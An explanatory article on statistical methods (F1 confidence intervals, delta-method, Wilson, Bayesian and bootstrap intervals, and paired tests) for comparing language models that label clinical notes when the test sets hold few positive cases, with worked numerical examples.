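# Significance testing for comparing language models on small labelled medical test sets

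## F1 scores, small medical test sets and what a significance test asks

Hospitals record much of their patient information as free text, such as admission notes, discharge summaries and pathology reports. Researchers now use large language models to label this text, for instance by whether a note records that the patient has diabetes. To choose between two models, they run both on a test set of notes that human readers have already labelled, and count how often each model agrees with the readers. The human labels are the reference, so a positive is a note that the readers labelled as recording the condition. Researchers usually summarise the counts with the F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds more of the positives and falls when it wrongly labels more notes as positive.

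When two models are compared, one will nearly always score higher, but a different batch of notes from the same hospital would have given somewhat different scores and perhaps a different winner. Significance tests are the standard way to judge whether this kind of chance variation could explain the gap between two scores. They are hardest to use well when the test set has only a few dozen positives, which is common in medicine.

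### Why medical test sets hold few positives

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 380 notes from two American institutions, with human labels for 29 conditions on every note. That makes about 11,000 labels, but most conditions are absent from most notes. Hypertension had 192 positives, alcohol abuse 25, HIV infection 12 and drug abuse 9, of which 8 came from one institution. Ten of the 29 conditions had fewer than 30 positives.

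For hypertension, the study's estimate of F1 for the Claude models was 93.3%, with a 95% confidence interval (a measure of uncertainty explained below) from 90.8% to 95.5%. For drug abuse, the estimate was 77.0%, with a much wider interval from 51.8% to 89.8%. The GPT models' estimate for drug abuse was 76.2%, with an interval almost as wide. Nine patients are too few to rank the two model families on that condition.

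Rare positives are a bigger problem because labelling is slow. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* (Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues, 2026) puts manual review by a trained clinician at 15 to 20 minutes per record. Where 5% of records are positive, a random sample needs about 500 records to yield 25 positives, or 125 to 167 hours of reading at that pace. A hundred positives would take 500 to 667 hours. Harder material takes longer. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five breast surgical oncologists spent roughly 1,025 hours on 1,336 cancer cases, about 46 minutes each. Having more than one person label each item also multiplies the work. In the dataset used in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025), two people labelled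 each sentence independently and then settled disagreements with a third.

Some labels don't need a specialist. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, research assistants took 2.5 minutes per note to judge whether a patient had come from a care facility, at a cost of $0.63 to $0.83 per note. At that price, labelling 2,000 notes would cost less than $1,700, so a test set for this kind of label probably doesn't need to be small.

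Researchers can also raise the number of positives by not sampling at random. To study eosinophilic esophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet, Ketchem and colleagues drew only on patients whose pathology reports contained the word "eosinophil". Their test set of 100 patients had 36 positives. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) started with 150 random patients per department at a Brazilian university hospital. Where a variable had too few positives, they ran keyword searches until it had at least 20, which is still not many. The share of positives in such a set no longer matches the clinic's, and some scores depend on that share. Notes found by keyword search may also be the easiest for a model to get right.

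### From four counts to one score

Each answer a model gives on a yes/no label falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a positive case that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is a positive case that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a negative case that the model flags, and a true negative (TN) is a negative case that it does not flag. The confusion matrix is a table of the number of answers in each group.

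Two ratios come from it. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of the positives that the model finds, TP / (TP + FN). Medical papers often call them positive predictive value and sensitivity. The F1 score is their harmonic mean: take the reciprocal of each, average the two reciprocals, and turn the result over again. The average of the reciprocals is (2TP + FP + FN) / 2TP, so

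F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If a program flags all 500 notes in a set where only 25 are positive, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.05. The ordinary average would be 0.53, which looks respectable, while F1 is 0.095.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, has the opposite problem. On the same 500 notes, a program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but never finds a patient, so its F1 is 0. For this reason, Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, suggest that F1 may be preferable to accuracy when a disease is rare.

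F1 avoids this problem because its formula leaves out true negatives. As *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out, their number can change by any amount without affecting the score. Whether this is desirable depends on the task. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) says it can be appropriate for document search and fraud detection, where the correctly ignored items are numerous and of no interest. The same applies to searching a hospital's archive for the few notes that mention a rare disease. But true negatives matter when deciding whom to operate on, because each one is a patient spared an unnecessary operation.

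The strongest critics of F1 are concerned with medical decisions. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 performance measures by two standards. The first was whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. The second was whether the measure covers only statistical performance or, if it goes further, properly accounts for the consequences of different errors. F1 was the only measure that met neither standard, and the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), kept that conclusion. The first objection has less force for a language model that only answers yes or no, since it supplies no probabilities. The second still applies in full, because F1 gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, while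 in medicine a missed case is typically worse than a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues also note that F1 changes if one treats the negatives as the class to find.

None of this has dislodged F1 from papers on clinical text, so the practical problem of comparing two F1 scores remains.

### Two models, 500 notes

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Two models, A and B, label the same 500 notes, of which 25 are positive.

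| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 20 | 18 |
| False negatives (FN) | 5 | 7 |
| False positives (FP) | 5 | 7 |
| True negatives (TN) | 470 | 468 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 97.2% |

For model A the formula gives 40 / (40 + 5 + 5) = 0.80, and for model B 36 / (36 + 7 + 7) = 0.72. Each model's precision equals its recall because it flags 25 notes, the same as the number of positives. The F1 gap is 0.08, which would look like a clear win for A in a results table. The accuracy gap is 0.8 percentage points. Adding 4,500 more negatives that both models classify correctly would shrink the accuracy gap to 0.08 points and leave both F1 scores unchanged. If the labels were swapped, so that the 475 negatives became the class to find, the F1 scores would be 0.989 and 0.985.

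The totals leave out which notes each model got right. Since both models read the same notes, their answers can be lined up one by one:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives (a flag is right) | 17 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Negatives (a flag is wrong) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 466 | 475 |

The models give the same answer on 490 of the 500 notes, so the whole gap of 0.08 comes from the other ten. B does better on three of those ten, with one positive that only B finds and two false alarms that only A raises. A test that uses this note-by-note table can detect smaller differences than one that uses only the two scores.

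Is the gap of 0.08 evidence that A is better on notes not yet seen?

### What a significance test asks

The question concerns more than these 500 notes. In *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023) treat the test set as a sample from a population of notes, and the F1 score on it as an estimate of the model's score across that population. Both models' population scores are unknown. The gap in the sample may reflect a gap between them, or only which 25 positive notes happened to be in the test set.

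A significance test measures how unusual the data would be if there were no difference, an assumption called the null hypothesis. For example, the null hypothesis might be that a coin is fair, and ten tosses might give eight heads. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses, 56 have eight or more heads and another 56 have two or fewer. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided from a fair coin, is therefore 112 / 1,024, or about 0.11. Before tossing, the experimenter sets a cut-off called the significance level, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no higher than that. At the 0.05 level, eight heads are not enough to reject it, but nine would be, with a p-value of about 0.02.

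When two models are compared, "no difference" could mean equal F1 scores in the population or equal shares of wrong answers, and a test of one is not a test of the other. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the p-value depends on a whole set of assumptions. These include the null hypothesis, how the data came about, and that nobody picked the analysis for its result. A small p-value shows that the data fit the whole set badly, but not which assumption is wrong.

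The most common mistake in reading a p-value is to take it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.11 does not mean there is an 11% chance that the coin is fair, or that models A and B are equally good. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability that it is. For the same reason, a p-value is not the probability that chance alone produced the gap. The American Statistical Association warned against both readings in 2016, in a list of six principles that Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reprinted. Another of the six is that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect. On a large enough test set, a gap in F1 too small to matter to any clinician can be highly significant.

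Training seems to help less than one would hope. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 19% of 397 doctors, dentists and medical students correctly interpreted a significant result. In another, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

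For small test sets, the most serious error is probably to read a p-value above 0.05 as proof of no difference. The weight of such a result depends on the power of the test, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a given true size. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Ten tosses will give a p-value of 0.05 or less only about 15% of the time, so we should expect not to reject the null hypothesis even though the coin is badly biased. With 100 tosses the power is about 98%, so failing to reject would be evidence against a bias this large.

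A confidence interval shows this uncertainty more directly. It gives the range of true values that the data do not reject at the chosen level. For eight heads in ten, a standard method gives a 95% interval from 44% to 97% for the coin's true rate of heads. The interval contains 50%, which agrees with the test, but it also contains 90%, which reporting only "not significant" would hide. The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals the method produces should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. In a Dutch study that Lytsy and colleagues include, about 2% of 562 students and researchers rejected all six false statements about an interval. A later critique disputed parts of that questionnaire, but other surveys with different questions also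 found high error rates.

Papers that report intervals for language models usually give one for each model's score. Checking whether two such intervals overlap can mislead. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, overlap even though a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. The relevant interval for comparing models A and B is the one around the gap of 0.08.

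## Why few positives make an F1 score uncertain

The gap of 0.08 between the models is a difference between two uncertain scores. Model A found 20 of the 25 positives and raised five false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. Finding one more positive would have raised its F1 to 42 / 51, or 0.824, and missing one more would have lowered it to 38 / 49, or 0.776. Either change involves one note out of 500 and moves the score by about 0.024, which is 30% of the gap.

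Adding negatives that the model classifies correctly does not make these jumps smaller, because true negatives do not enter the F1 formula. Adding positives does. With ten times as many positives and errors, finding one more positive would raise F1 only from 0.80 to 0.802. F1's stability therefore depends mainly on S, the number of positives, and hardly at all on N, the number of notes.

### The standard error of an F1 score

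The usual measure of this instability is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the score on one sample and the score in the whole population. Accuracy is a simple share p of the N notes, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p) / N), or 0.006 for model A. F1 is harder, because its denominator also changes from sample to sample. The delta method gets around this by treating the formula as a straight line near the observed score, so that each note adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For F1 that amount is

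(2tp − F1(2tp + fp + fn)) / (2TP + FP + FN).

The lower-case tp is 1 if a note is a true positive and 0 otherwise, and fp and fn work the same way. The capitals are the totals across all notes, so the denominator for model A is 50. Each of its 20 true positives contributes (2 − 0.80 × 2) / 50 = 0.008. Each of its ten errors, whether a false positive or a false negative, contributes −0.80 / 50 = −0.016. The 470 true negatives contribute nothing.

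If the notes are independent draws from the population, the squares of these contributions add up to an estimate of the score's variance, and the square root of that estimate is the standard error. For model A, the true positives contribute 20 × 0.008² = 0.00128 and the errors 10 × 0.016² = 0.00256. The total is 0.00384, so the standard error is 0.062. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so model A's runs from 0.68 to 0.92. For model B, the standard error is 0.072 and the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.86.

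The sum of squares simplifies to a short formula, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also derive:

variance of F1 = F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN).

(The CLT of their title is the central limit theorem, the result that justifies intervals based on the normal curve.) The denominator equals the number of positives plus the number of flags, since each true positive belongs to both groups. N does not appear anywhere. For a model that scores 0.80 and flags as many notes as there are positives, the formula gives:

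| Positives (S) | Notes, if 5% are positive | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.098 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| 25 | 500 | 0.062 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.031 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 0.015 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

Halving the width of the interval around an F1 score takes four times as many positives. The same rule applies to recall and precision, the two measures that F1 combines. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, notes that the sample size for recall is the number of positives, and for precision it is the number of notes the model flags. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 0.80 to within 0.10 either way takes about 60 positives, and to within 0.05 about 245. If 5% of notes are positive, finding 245 positives means labelling 4,900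 notes.

### When the normal curve does not fit

A 95% Wald interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that scores from repeated samples would follow a symmetrical normal curve. That assumption is poor when positives are few and the score is high, because F1 cannot rise above 1 but can fall much further. A model that finds nine of ten positives and raises one false alarm scores 0.90, and its Wald interval reaches 1.04. A model that finds all of nine positives with no false alarms has a standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 1 to 1 and shows no uncertainty, even though the test set had only nine positives.

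Lam and colleagues compared the Wald interval with three alternatives. They start from a score called F\*, which is TP / (TP + FP + FN), the share of true positives among all notes that are positive, flagged or both. Model A has 30 such notes and got 20 of them right, so its F\* is 0.667. F1 equals 2F\* / (1 + F\*), so an interval for F\* converts directly into one for F1. This is useful because F\* is a plain proportion, and good intervals for proportions have existed for about a century.

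The Clopper-Pearson interval works directly with binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the true share at which 20 or more successes in 30 would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the share at which 20 or fewer would. For model A, these are 0.472 and 0.827, which convert to F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.91. For a simple proportion, the method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

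The Wilson interval also uses the normal curve, but it calculates a separate standard error for each candidate true value, whereas the Wald method uses a single one based on the observed score. A candidate stays in the interval if the observed score is within 1.96 of that candidate's standard errors. With 30 notes, a true F\* of 0.50 would give a standard error of 0.091. The observed 0.667 would then be 1.8 standard errors away, so 0.50 is in the interval. If the true F\* were 0.48, the observed value would be 2.05 standard errors away, so 0.48 is excluded. The full interval for F\* is 0.488 to 0.808, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.66 to 0.89. Lam and colleagues call this the Wilson indirect method. Their Wilson direct method tests candidate values of F1 itself and gives 0.63 to 0.89.

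They simulated a million test sets for each of 18 settings to see how often each interval contains the true score. One setting, which closely matches model A, has 50 documents, half of them positive, and true precision and recall of 0.80, so the expected counts are 20 true positives, five misses and five false alarms.

| Method | Interval for model A's F1 | Coverage in the matching simulation |
|---|---|---|
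| Wald | 0.68 to 0.92 | 92.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.64 to 0.91 | 96.8% |
| Wilson direct | 0.63 to 0.89 | 94.9% |
| Wilson indirect | 0.66 to 0.89 | 95.2% |

With 25 documents, 12 or 13 of them positive, the Wald interval's coverage fell to 90.5%, and nearly a quarter of its intervals extended outside the range 0 to 1. Coverage for both Wilson methods stayed within half a percentage point of 95%. These simulations did not test rare positives, which made up 50% or 80% of every set. None of the four intervals uses true negatives, so the results should still apply reasonably well to 25 positives among 500 notes. However, the number of positives varies more between samples when positives are rare, which could lower coverage a little.

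The choice of interval method matters less as the number of positives grows. In a worked example, Lam and colleagues trained a language model to pick out suggestions among 833 posts from a software forum, of which 87 were positive. The model's F1 score was 0.740, and the four intervals were all between 0.133 and 0.139 wide, so no method gave a precise estimate with 87 positives. For the model with nine positives and no errors, the choice matters a great deal. The Wilson indirect interval runs from 0.82 to 1, which is much more believable for nine patients than the Wald interval's single point.

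### Averages over several classes

When a clinical label has more than two values, such as never, former or current smoker, papers usually report one of two averages. The micro-averaged F1 is calculated from the pooled counts of all classes, while the macro-averaged F1 is the ordinary average of the classes' separate F1 scores. Takahashi and colleagues used the delta method to derive confidence intervals for both.

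If every item has exactly one true class and one predicted class, each wrong answer is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. The micro-averaged F1 then equals accuracy and has the same standard error. The macro average needs a longer formula, partly because a single mistake lowers two classes' scores. In the paper's example, 100 items fall into classes of 7, 74 and 19, with F1 scores of 0.308, 0.927 and 0.833. The micro average is 0.87, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.94. The macro average is 0.69, and its interval from 0.56 to 0.82 is almost twice as wide. Nearly three quarters of the macro average's variance comes from the F1 of the smallest class, because those seven items determine a third of the score.

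These are Wald-type intervals, and their coverage also falls short in small samples. In simulations where one class held 80% of the items and two held 10% each, coverage for the macro-averaged F1 was 79.0% with 25 items, 86.4% with 50, 91.4% with 100 and 94.4% with 500, when each small class had 50 items. Takahashi and colleagues thought such small samples unlikely in typical applications, but a class with ten cases is not unusual in clinical text.

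Averaging F1 over "yes" and "no" can also obscure a model's result on the positives. Model A's micro-averaged F1 is 0.98, the same as its accuracy. Its macro average is 0.895, halfway between its F1 of 0.80 on the positives and 0.989 on the negatives. The standard error of the macro average is 0.032, about half that of the F1 on the positives, but the gap between A and B also shrinks by about half, from 0.08 to 0.042, so averaging does not make the comparison more precise.

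### Bayesian intervals

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Precision, Recall and F-Score, with Implication for Evaluation* (Goutte and Gaussier, 2005) introduced a Bayesian approach that does not use the normal curve. The unknowns are four proportions, one for each cell of the confusion matrix. A prior distribution describes how plausible each possible set of proportions is before any data are seen. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each set is afterwards. The standard distribution for proportions that sum to 1 is the Dirichlet distribution, and its simplest version treats every possible set of four as equally plausible.

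With this uniform prior, updating means adding one to each count. Model A's 20 true positives, five misses, five false alarms and 470 true negatives become 21, 6, 6 and 471, and these four numbers define the posterior. A computer draws a few thousand sets of proportions from it, calculates F1 for each and discards the lowest and highest 2.5%. For model A, the remaining values range from 0.64 to 0.88, which is called a 95% credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true F1, provided one accepts the prior.

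Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items should use Bayesian intervals or, where they exist, specialised ones such as Wilson's. In their first experiment, on the accuracy of a single model, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 test sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size.

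Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulation for F1, drawing true proportions for the four cells of the confusion matrix from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. They compared several kinds of interval, including the bootstrap, which creates new test sets by drawing items from the original one with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting F1 scores as the interval. For model A, this interval is roughly 0.66 to 0.91. In the simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true F1 too rarely, while the Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also rate delta-method intervals as unreliable for small samples.

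This last result is weaker evidence than it looks. If a simulation draws its true values from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumes, probability theory guarantees that the method's 95% intervals will contain the true value 95% of the time on average. The simulation is a fair test of the bootstrap and the delta method, but it does not show how the Bayesian interval performs when the prior is wrong.

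The uniform prior is badly wrong for a rare condition. It implies that half of all notes are positive on average, and that only 0.7% of test sets come from a population where 5% or fewer of the notes are positive. It also implies an average F1 of 0.45, with a one-in-nine chance that the true score is above 0.80. Few people would expect this of a current language model reading discharge summaries. Bowyer and colleagues tested mismatched priors for accuracy and for comparisons between models. For accuracy, the Bayesian intervals became too wide on small samples, but the problem faded quickly as the samples grew. They report no such test for F1.

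In the example, the prior adds one to each cell, which lowers model A's F1 from 0.80 to 42 / 54, or 0.778, about as much as missing one more patient would. With 250 positives and the same error rates, F1 would fall only to 0.798. The prior has the most effect on good models tested on tiny samples. If a model finds all nine positives and raises no false alarms, its Bayesian interval runs from 0.74 to 0.99, which excludes the model's actual score of 1.

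### Tests with rare positives and real data

Anglin simulated test sets in which 10% of texts were positive and the true precision and recall were fixed at values from 0.50 to 0.95 rather than drawn from a prior. With 30 to 100 texts, and so three to ten positives on average, bootstrap intervals for F1 rarely reached even 90% coverage. With 100 to 300 texts, they often still fell short of 95%. Anglin's remedy, adding one imaginary text to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before drawing the bootstrap samples, raised coverage to 95% or above in nearly all conditions.

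The remedy uses the same adjusted counts as the uniform Bayesian prior, so the two intervals should be close. The Bayesian interval therefore probably also works tolerably well with rare positives, even though its prior describes them badly. The pull towards lower scores may help, because an ordinary bootstrap interval tends to be too high when a sample happens to contain few errors. But Anglin reports averages over ranges of sample sizes, which could hide poor coverage at particular sizes.

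The bootstrap also performs poorly on simple proportions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested intervals for answers that are either right or wrong, as in recall. In simulations, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 items, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100, while coverage for Wilson intervals stayed between 94.6% and 96.0%. On real evaluation data, the bootstrap's coverage rose to 86% with 15 items and 91% with 30, but Wilson intervals still did better. The bootstrap falls short partly because resampling a sample without errors can only produce more samples without errors, which reduces the interval to a single point.

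A large study of medical images, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable to the bootstrap. They took 19 trained models on each of 12 classification tasks and simulated new test sets that resembled the real ones. They judged the ordinary percentile bootstrap to be the most robust method across all the measures they tried. For accuracy, the Wilson interval had a meaningful advantage only below about 25 cases. For F1, a corrected version of the bootstrap called BCa had better coverage on small samples.

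The disagreement is probably smaller than it appears, because André and colleagues count all cases, and 50 cases spread evenly over two classes include far more positives than 50 notes on a rare disease. In their results with 50 cases, the bootstrap interval for accuracy performed exceptionally badly only when the test set was imbalanced. Accuracy reached about 94% coverage with roughly 50 cases, but macro-averaged accuracy needed about three times as many. An interval with good coverage can still be wide, and a typical classification task needed about 250 cases to narrow it to a width of 0.1.

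A large N does not make an F1 interval reliable if the model gets few positives right. Yuan and Jiang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining*, build intervals for F1 and many other measures from per-item contributions like those above. One of their tests used 3,333 sea snails and a classifier that had to pick out those with six growth rings. The classifier's true F0.5 (a relative of F1 that gives precision more weight) was only 0.065, and the nominal 95% interval contained the true score 90% of the time.

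Yuan and Jiang propose a correction that enlarges the variance, which raised coverage in that case to 97%. The correction is crude when positives are rare. For model A, it would increase the standard error from 0.062 to 0.089 and widen the interval to 0.63–0.97.

For a single F1 score on a small test set, the Wilson indirect interval looks like the best default. It needs only three counts and no simulation, and its coverage was close to 95% in the setting that most resembles model A. Anglin's adjusted bootstrap is a reasonable alternative and has been tested with rarer positives. Neither method gives an interval for the difference in F1 between A and B, which must account for the fact that both models were tested on the same notes.

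## Testing both models on the same notes

Some samples of notes are easier to label than others. If most of the 25 positive notes state the condition outright, models A and B will probably both score higher than they would across the whole population of notes. If several only hint at it, both will probably score lower. Luck of this kind moves the two scores in the same direction, so much of it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The formula for the variance of a difference shows how much:

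Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

A and B are the two models' F1 scores. Cov(A, B) is their covariance, which measures how much the scores rise and fall together from one test set to the next. Dividing it by the product of the two standard errors gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The covariance and correlation are both zero if each model labels a separate sample.

The delta method gives a variance of 0.00384 for model A's score and 0.00516 for model B's. Without the covariance, the standard error of the gap is √0.00900, or 0.095. The gap of 0.08 is then 0.84 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.40 and a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.27. A and B labelled the same 500 notes, so these figures, which would be right for two separate batches, overstate the uncertainty if the models tend to fail on the same notes.

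### How closely two systems' scores move together

Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, measured this tendency, which many common tests in language processing then ignored. Two programs, one based on stored examples and the other on learned rules, searched a test set for 748 grammatical relations, such as subjects and objects. Yeh compared their recall on ten subsets. The median correlation was 0.38, with nine values between 0.29 and 0.53 and one of −0.05. Yeh then made 40 comparisons between variants of the rule-based program with different starting conditions or training data. All 40 correlations were positive, 37 were at least 0.50, and 13 were at least 0.80.

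If both scores have the same standard error s and their correlation is r, the standard error of the gap is s√(2(1 − r)). Wrongly assuming independence overstates this standard error by a factor of 1.27 at a correlation of 0.38, 1.41 at 0.50 and 2.24 at 0.80. A gap has to be larger by the same factor to count as significant. Ignoring the pairing probably does the most harm when comparing two prompts for the same language model, because they resemble Yeh's variants.

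Yeh measured recall, but considered F1 too complicated for the standard paired tests and proposed a randomization test for it instead. Ju and Jiang (2021), in *A Note on Comparison of F-measures*, measured the correlation for F1. They trained two standard classifiers on each of three public datasets and drew 1,200 test sets of 1,000 items from each dataset. Across the test sets they kept for analysis, the correlation between the two classifiers' F1 scores was 0.35 for the abalone data, 0.74 for white wine and 0.34 for seismic activity.

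On the wine data, the gap between the classifiers averaged 2.42 standard errors from zero when Ju and Jiang included the covariance, and 1.38 with an earlier method that assumed independence. The cut-off for significance at the 0.05 level is 1.96, so the gap would typically be significant only when the covariance was included.

### A paired test for F1

Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues developed a large-sample test for comparing two models on the same notes in *Hypothesis testing procedure for binary and multi-class F1-scores in the paired design* (2023). The null hypothesis is that models A and B have equal F1 scores in the population. For a yes/no label, each note belongs to one of eight cells, depending on whether it is positive, whether A flags it and whether B flags it. The test uses a multinomial model, which treats the notes as independent draws with a fixed but unknown probability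 of landing in each cell.

In a large sample, the observed shares of the eight cells approximately follow a joint normal distribution. Both F1 scores are functions of these shares, so the delta method can supply their covariance as well as their variances. The test statistic is

z = (F1 of A − F1 of B) / √(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)).

If the null hypothesis holds, z approximately follows a standard normal curve, which gives the p-value.

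The calculation needs no separate formula for the covariance. Under the delta method, each note's contribution to the gap is its contribution to A's F1 minus its contribution to B's. The variance of the gap is the sum of the squares of these differences.

| Notes | Count | A's amount | B's amount | Difference | Count × difference² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives both find | 17 | 0.0080 | 0.0112 | −0.0032 | 0.00017 |
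| Positives only A finds | 3 | 0.0080 | −0.0144 | 0.0224 | 0.00151 |
| Positives only B finds | 1 | −0.0160 | 0.0112 | −0.0272 | 0.00074 |
| Positives both miss | 4 | −0.0160 | −0.0144 | −0.0016 | 0.00001 |
| Negatives both flag | 3 | −0.0160 | −0.0144 | −0.0016 | 0.00001 |
| Negatives only A flags | 2 | −0.0160 | 0 | −0.0160 | 0.00051 |
| Negatives only B flags | 4 | 0 | −0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.00083 |
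| Negatives neither flags | 466 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.00378, so the standard error of the gap is 0.061 instead of 0.095. The gap is 1.30 standard errors from zero, the p-value is 0.19, and the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.20. Even with pairing, the data are consistent with a true gap of zero, a small advantage for B, or a large advantage for A.

About 95% of the variance comes from the ten discordant notes. The 24 notes that both models get wrong or both correctly flag add very little, because their effects on the two scores nearly cancel. The correlation between the scores is 0.59. Without pairing, each model would need its own test set of about 1,190 notes, including 60 positives, to get an equally small standard error.

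Pairing narrows the interval only because A and B tend to succeed and fail on the same notes. If each model tended to succeed where the other failed, the covariance would be negative, and the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one but still the right one to use.

Ju and Jiang give an explicit covariance formula for the same calculation, but the printed version appears to be missing a factor of 2 in the terms for true positives. As printed, it would give 0.054 instead of 0.062 for model A's own standard error. Their reported variances mostly agree well with their simulations, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula. They also point out that the test compares the two models as they stand and does not cover how the scores might change if the models were retrained on different data.

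### More than two classes

Takahashi and colleagues extended the test to the micro-averaged and macro-averaged F1, and to a less common macro F1 computed from the mean precision and mean recall over the classes. With r classes, the joint table has r × r × r cells, or 216 for six classes, but the reasoning is the same. For the usual macro F1, each note's contribution is the mean of its contributions to the separate class scores.

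Averaging over "yes" and "no" hardly changes the result for A and B. The macro-averaged gap has a standard error of 0.032 (p = 0.19), and the micro-averaged gap has a standard error of 0.0063 (p = 0.21).

One study compared an image-recognition program with board-certified dermatologists on about 2,000 skin lesions of six types. The program was significantly better by the F1 test. Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, reanalysed the data with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which, unlike F1, counts true negatives, and reached the same conclusion. The macro-averaged MCC was 0.812 for the program and 0.723 for the dermatologists, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.056 to 0.122. The rarest lesion type had 45 cases, which is more positives than A and B were tested on.

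### How the test behaves with few positives

The normal approximation needs enough data. Yamamoto (2024), a co-author of the F1 test, says in the grant report *Developing new statistical methods and designs for clinical research involving categorical variables* that multi-class F1 intervals need about 200 to 300 items in many scenarios. That figure refers to all items, not just positives. If 5% of notes are positive, 300 notes contain only 15 positives.

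More detailed figures exist for the MCC. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, used the same eight-cell table and delta method to build intervals for the difference between two models. They simulated a million test sets for each of several pairs of models, with 10% of items positive:

| Items | Expected positives | Coverage of the 95% interval |
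|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 90.3% to 92.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 92.8% to 93.9% |
| 500 | 50 | 94.6% to 94.8% |

F1 and the MCC are different scores, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that with 25 positives the paired interval is slightly too narrow and the p-value slightly too small. Correcting for that would make the gap between A and B look even less significant.

Itaya and colleagues also tried transforming the difference before applying the normal curve. This raised coverage in every setting with 50 items, but by less than one percentage point. Coverage can be lower for macro averages when a class is tiny. In one of Tamura and colleagues' simulations, the smallest of three classes held 9% of the items. With 50 items, four or five of them in that class, coverage for the difference in macro-averaged MCC was 89.7%. It rose to 92.8% with 100 items and 94.7% with 400.

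The delta method becomes unreliable when a model finds almost no positives. In most of Ju and Jiang's seismic test sets, one classifier had fewer than five true positives, and the method overestimated the variance of its F1 by about 80%. They also had to discard 291 of the 1,200 seismic test sets because a variance came out infinite.

Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, simulated the F1 test with its covariance term set to zero. With 20 positives among 1,000 items, the test detected a true difference between F1 scores of 0.615 and 0.720 only 11.5% of the time. This result is a poor guide to the test's power in a paired comparison, where a positive covariance would reduce the standard error. Their own method, psF1, also assumes that the two models' answers are independent.

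### Why overlapping intervals do not show that models are equal

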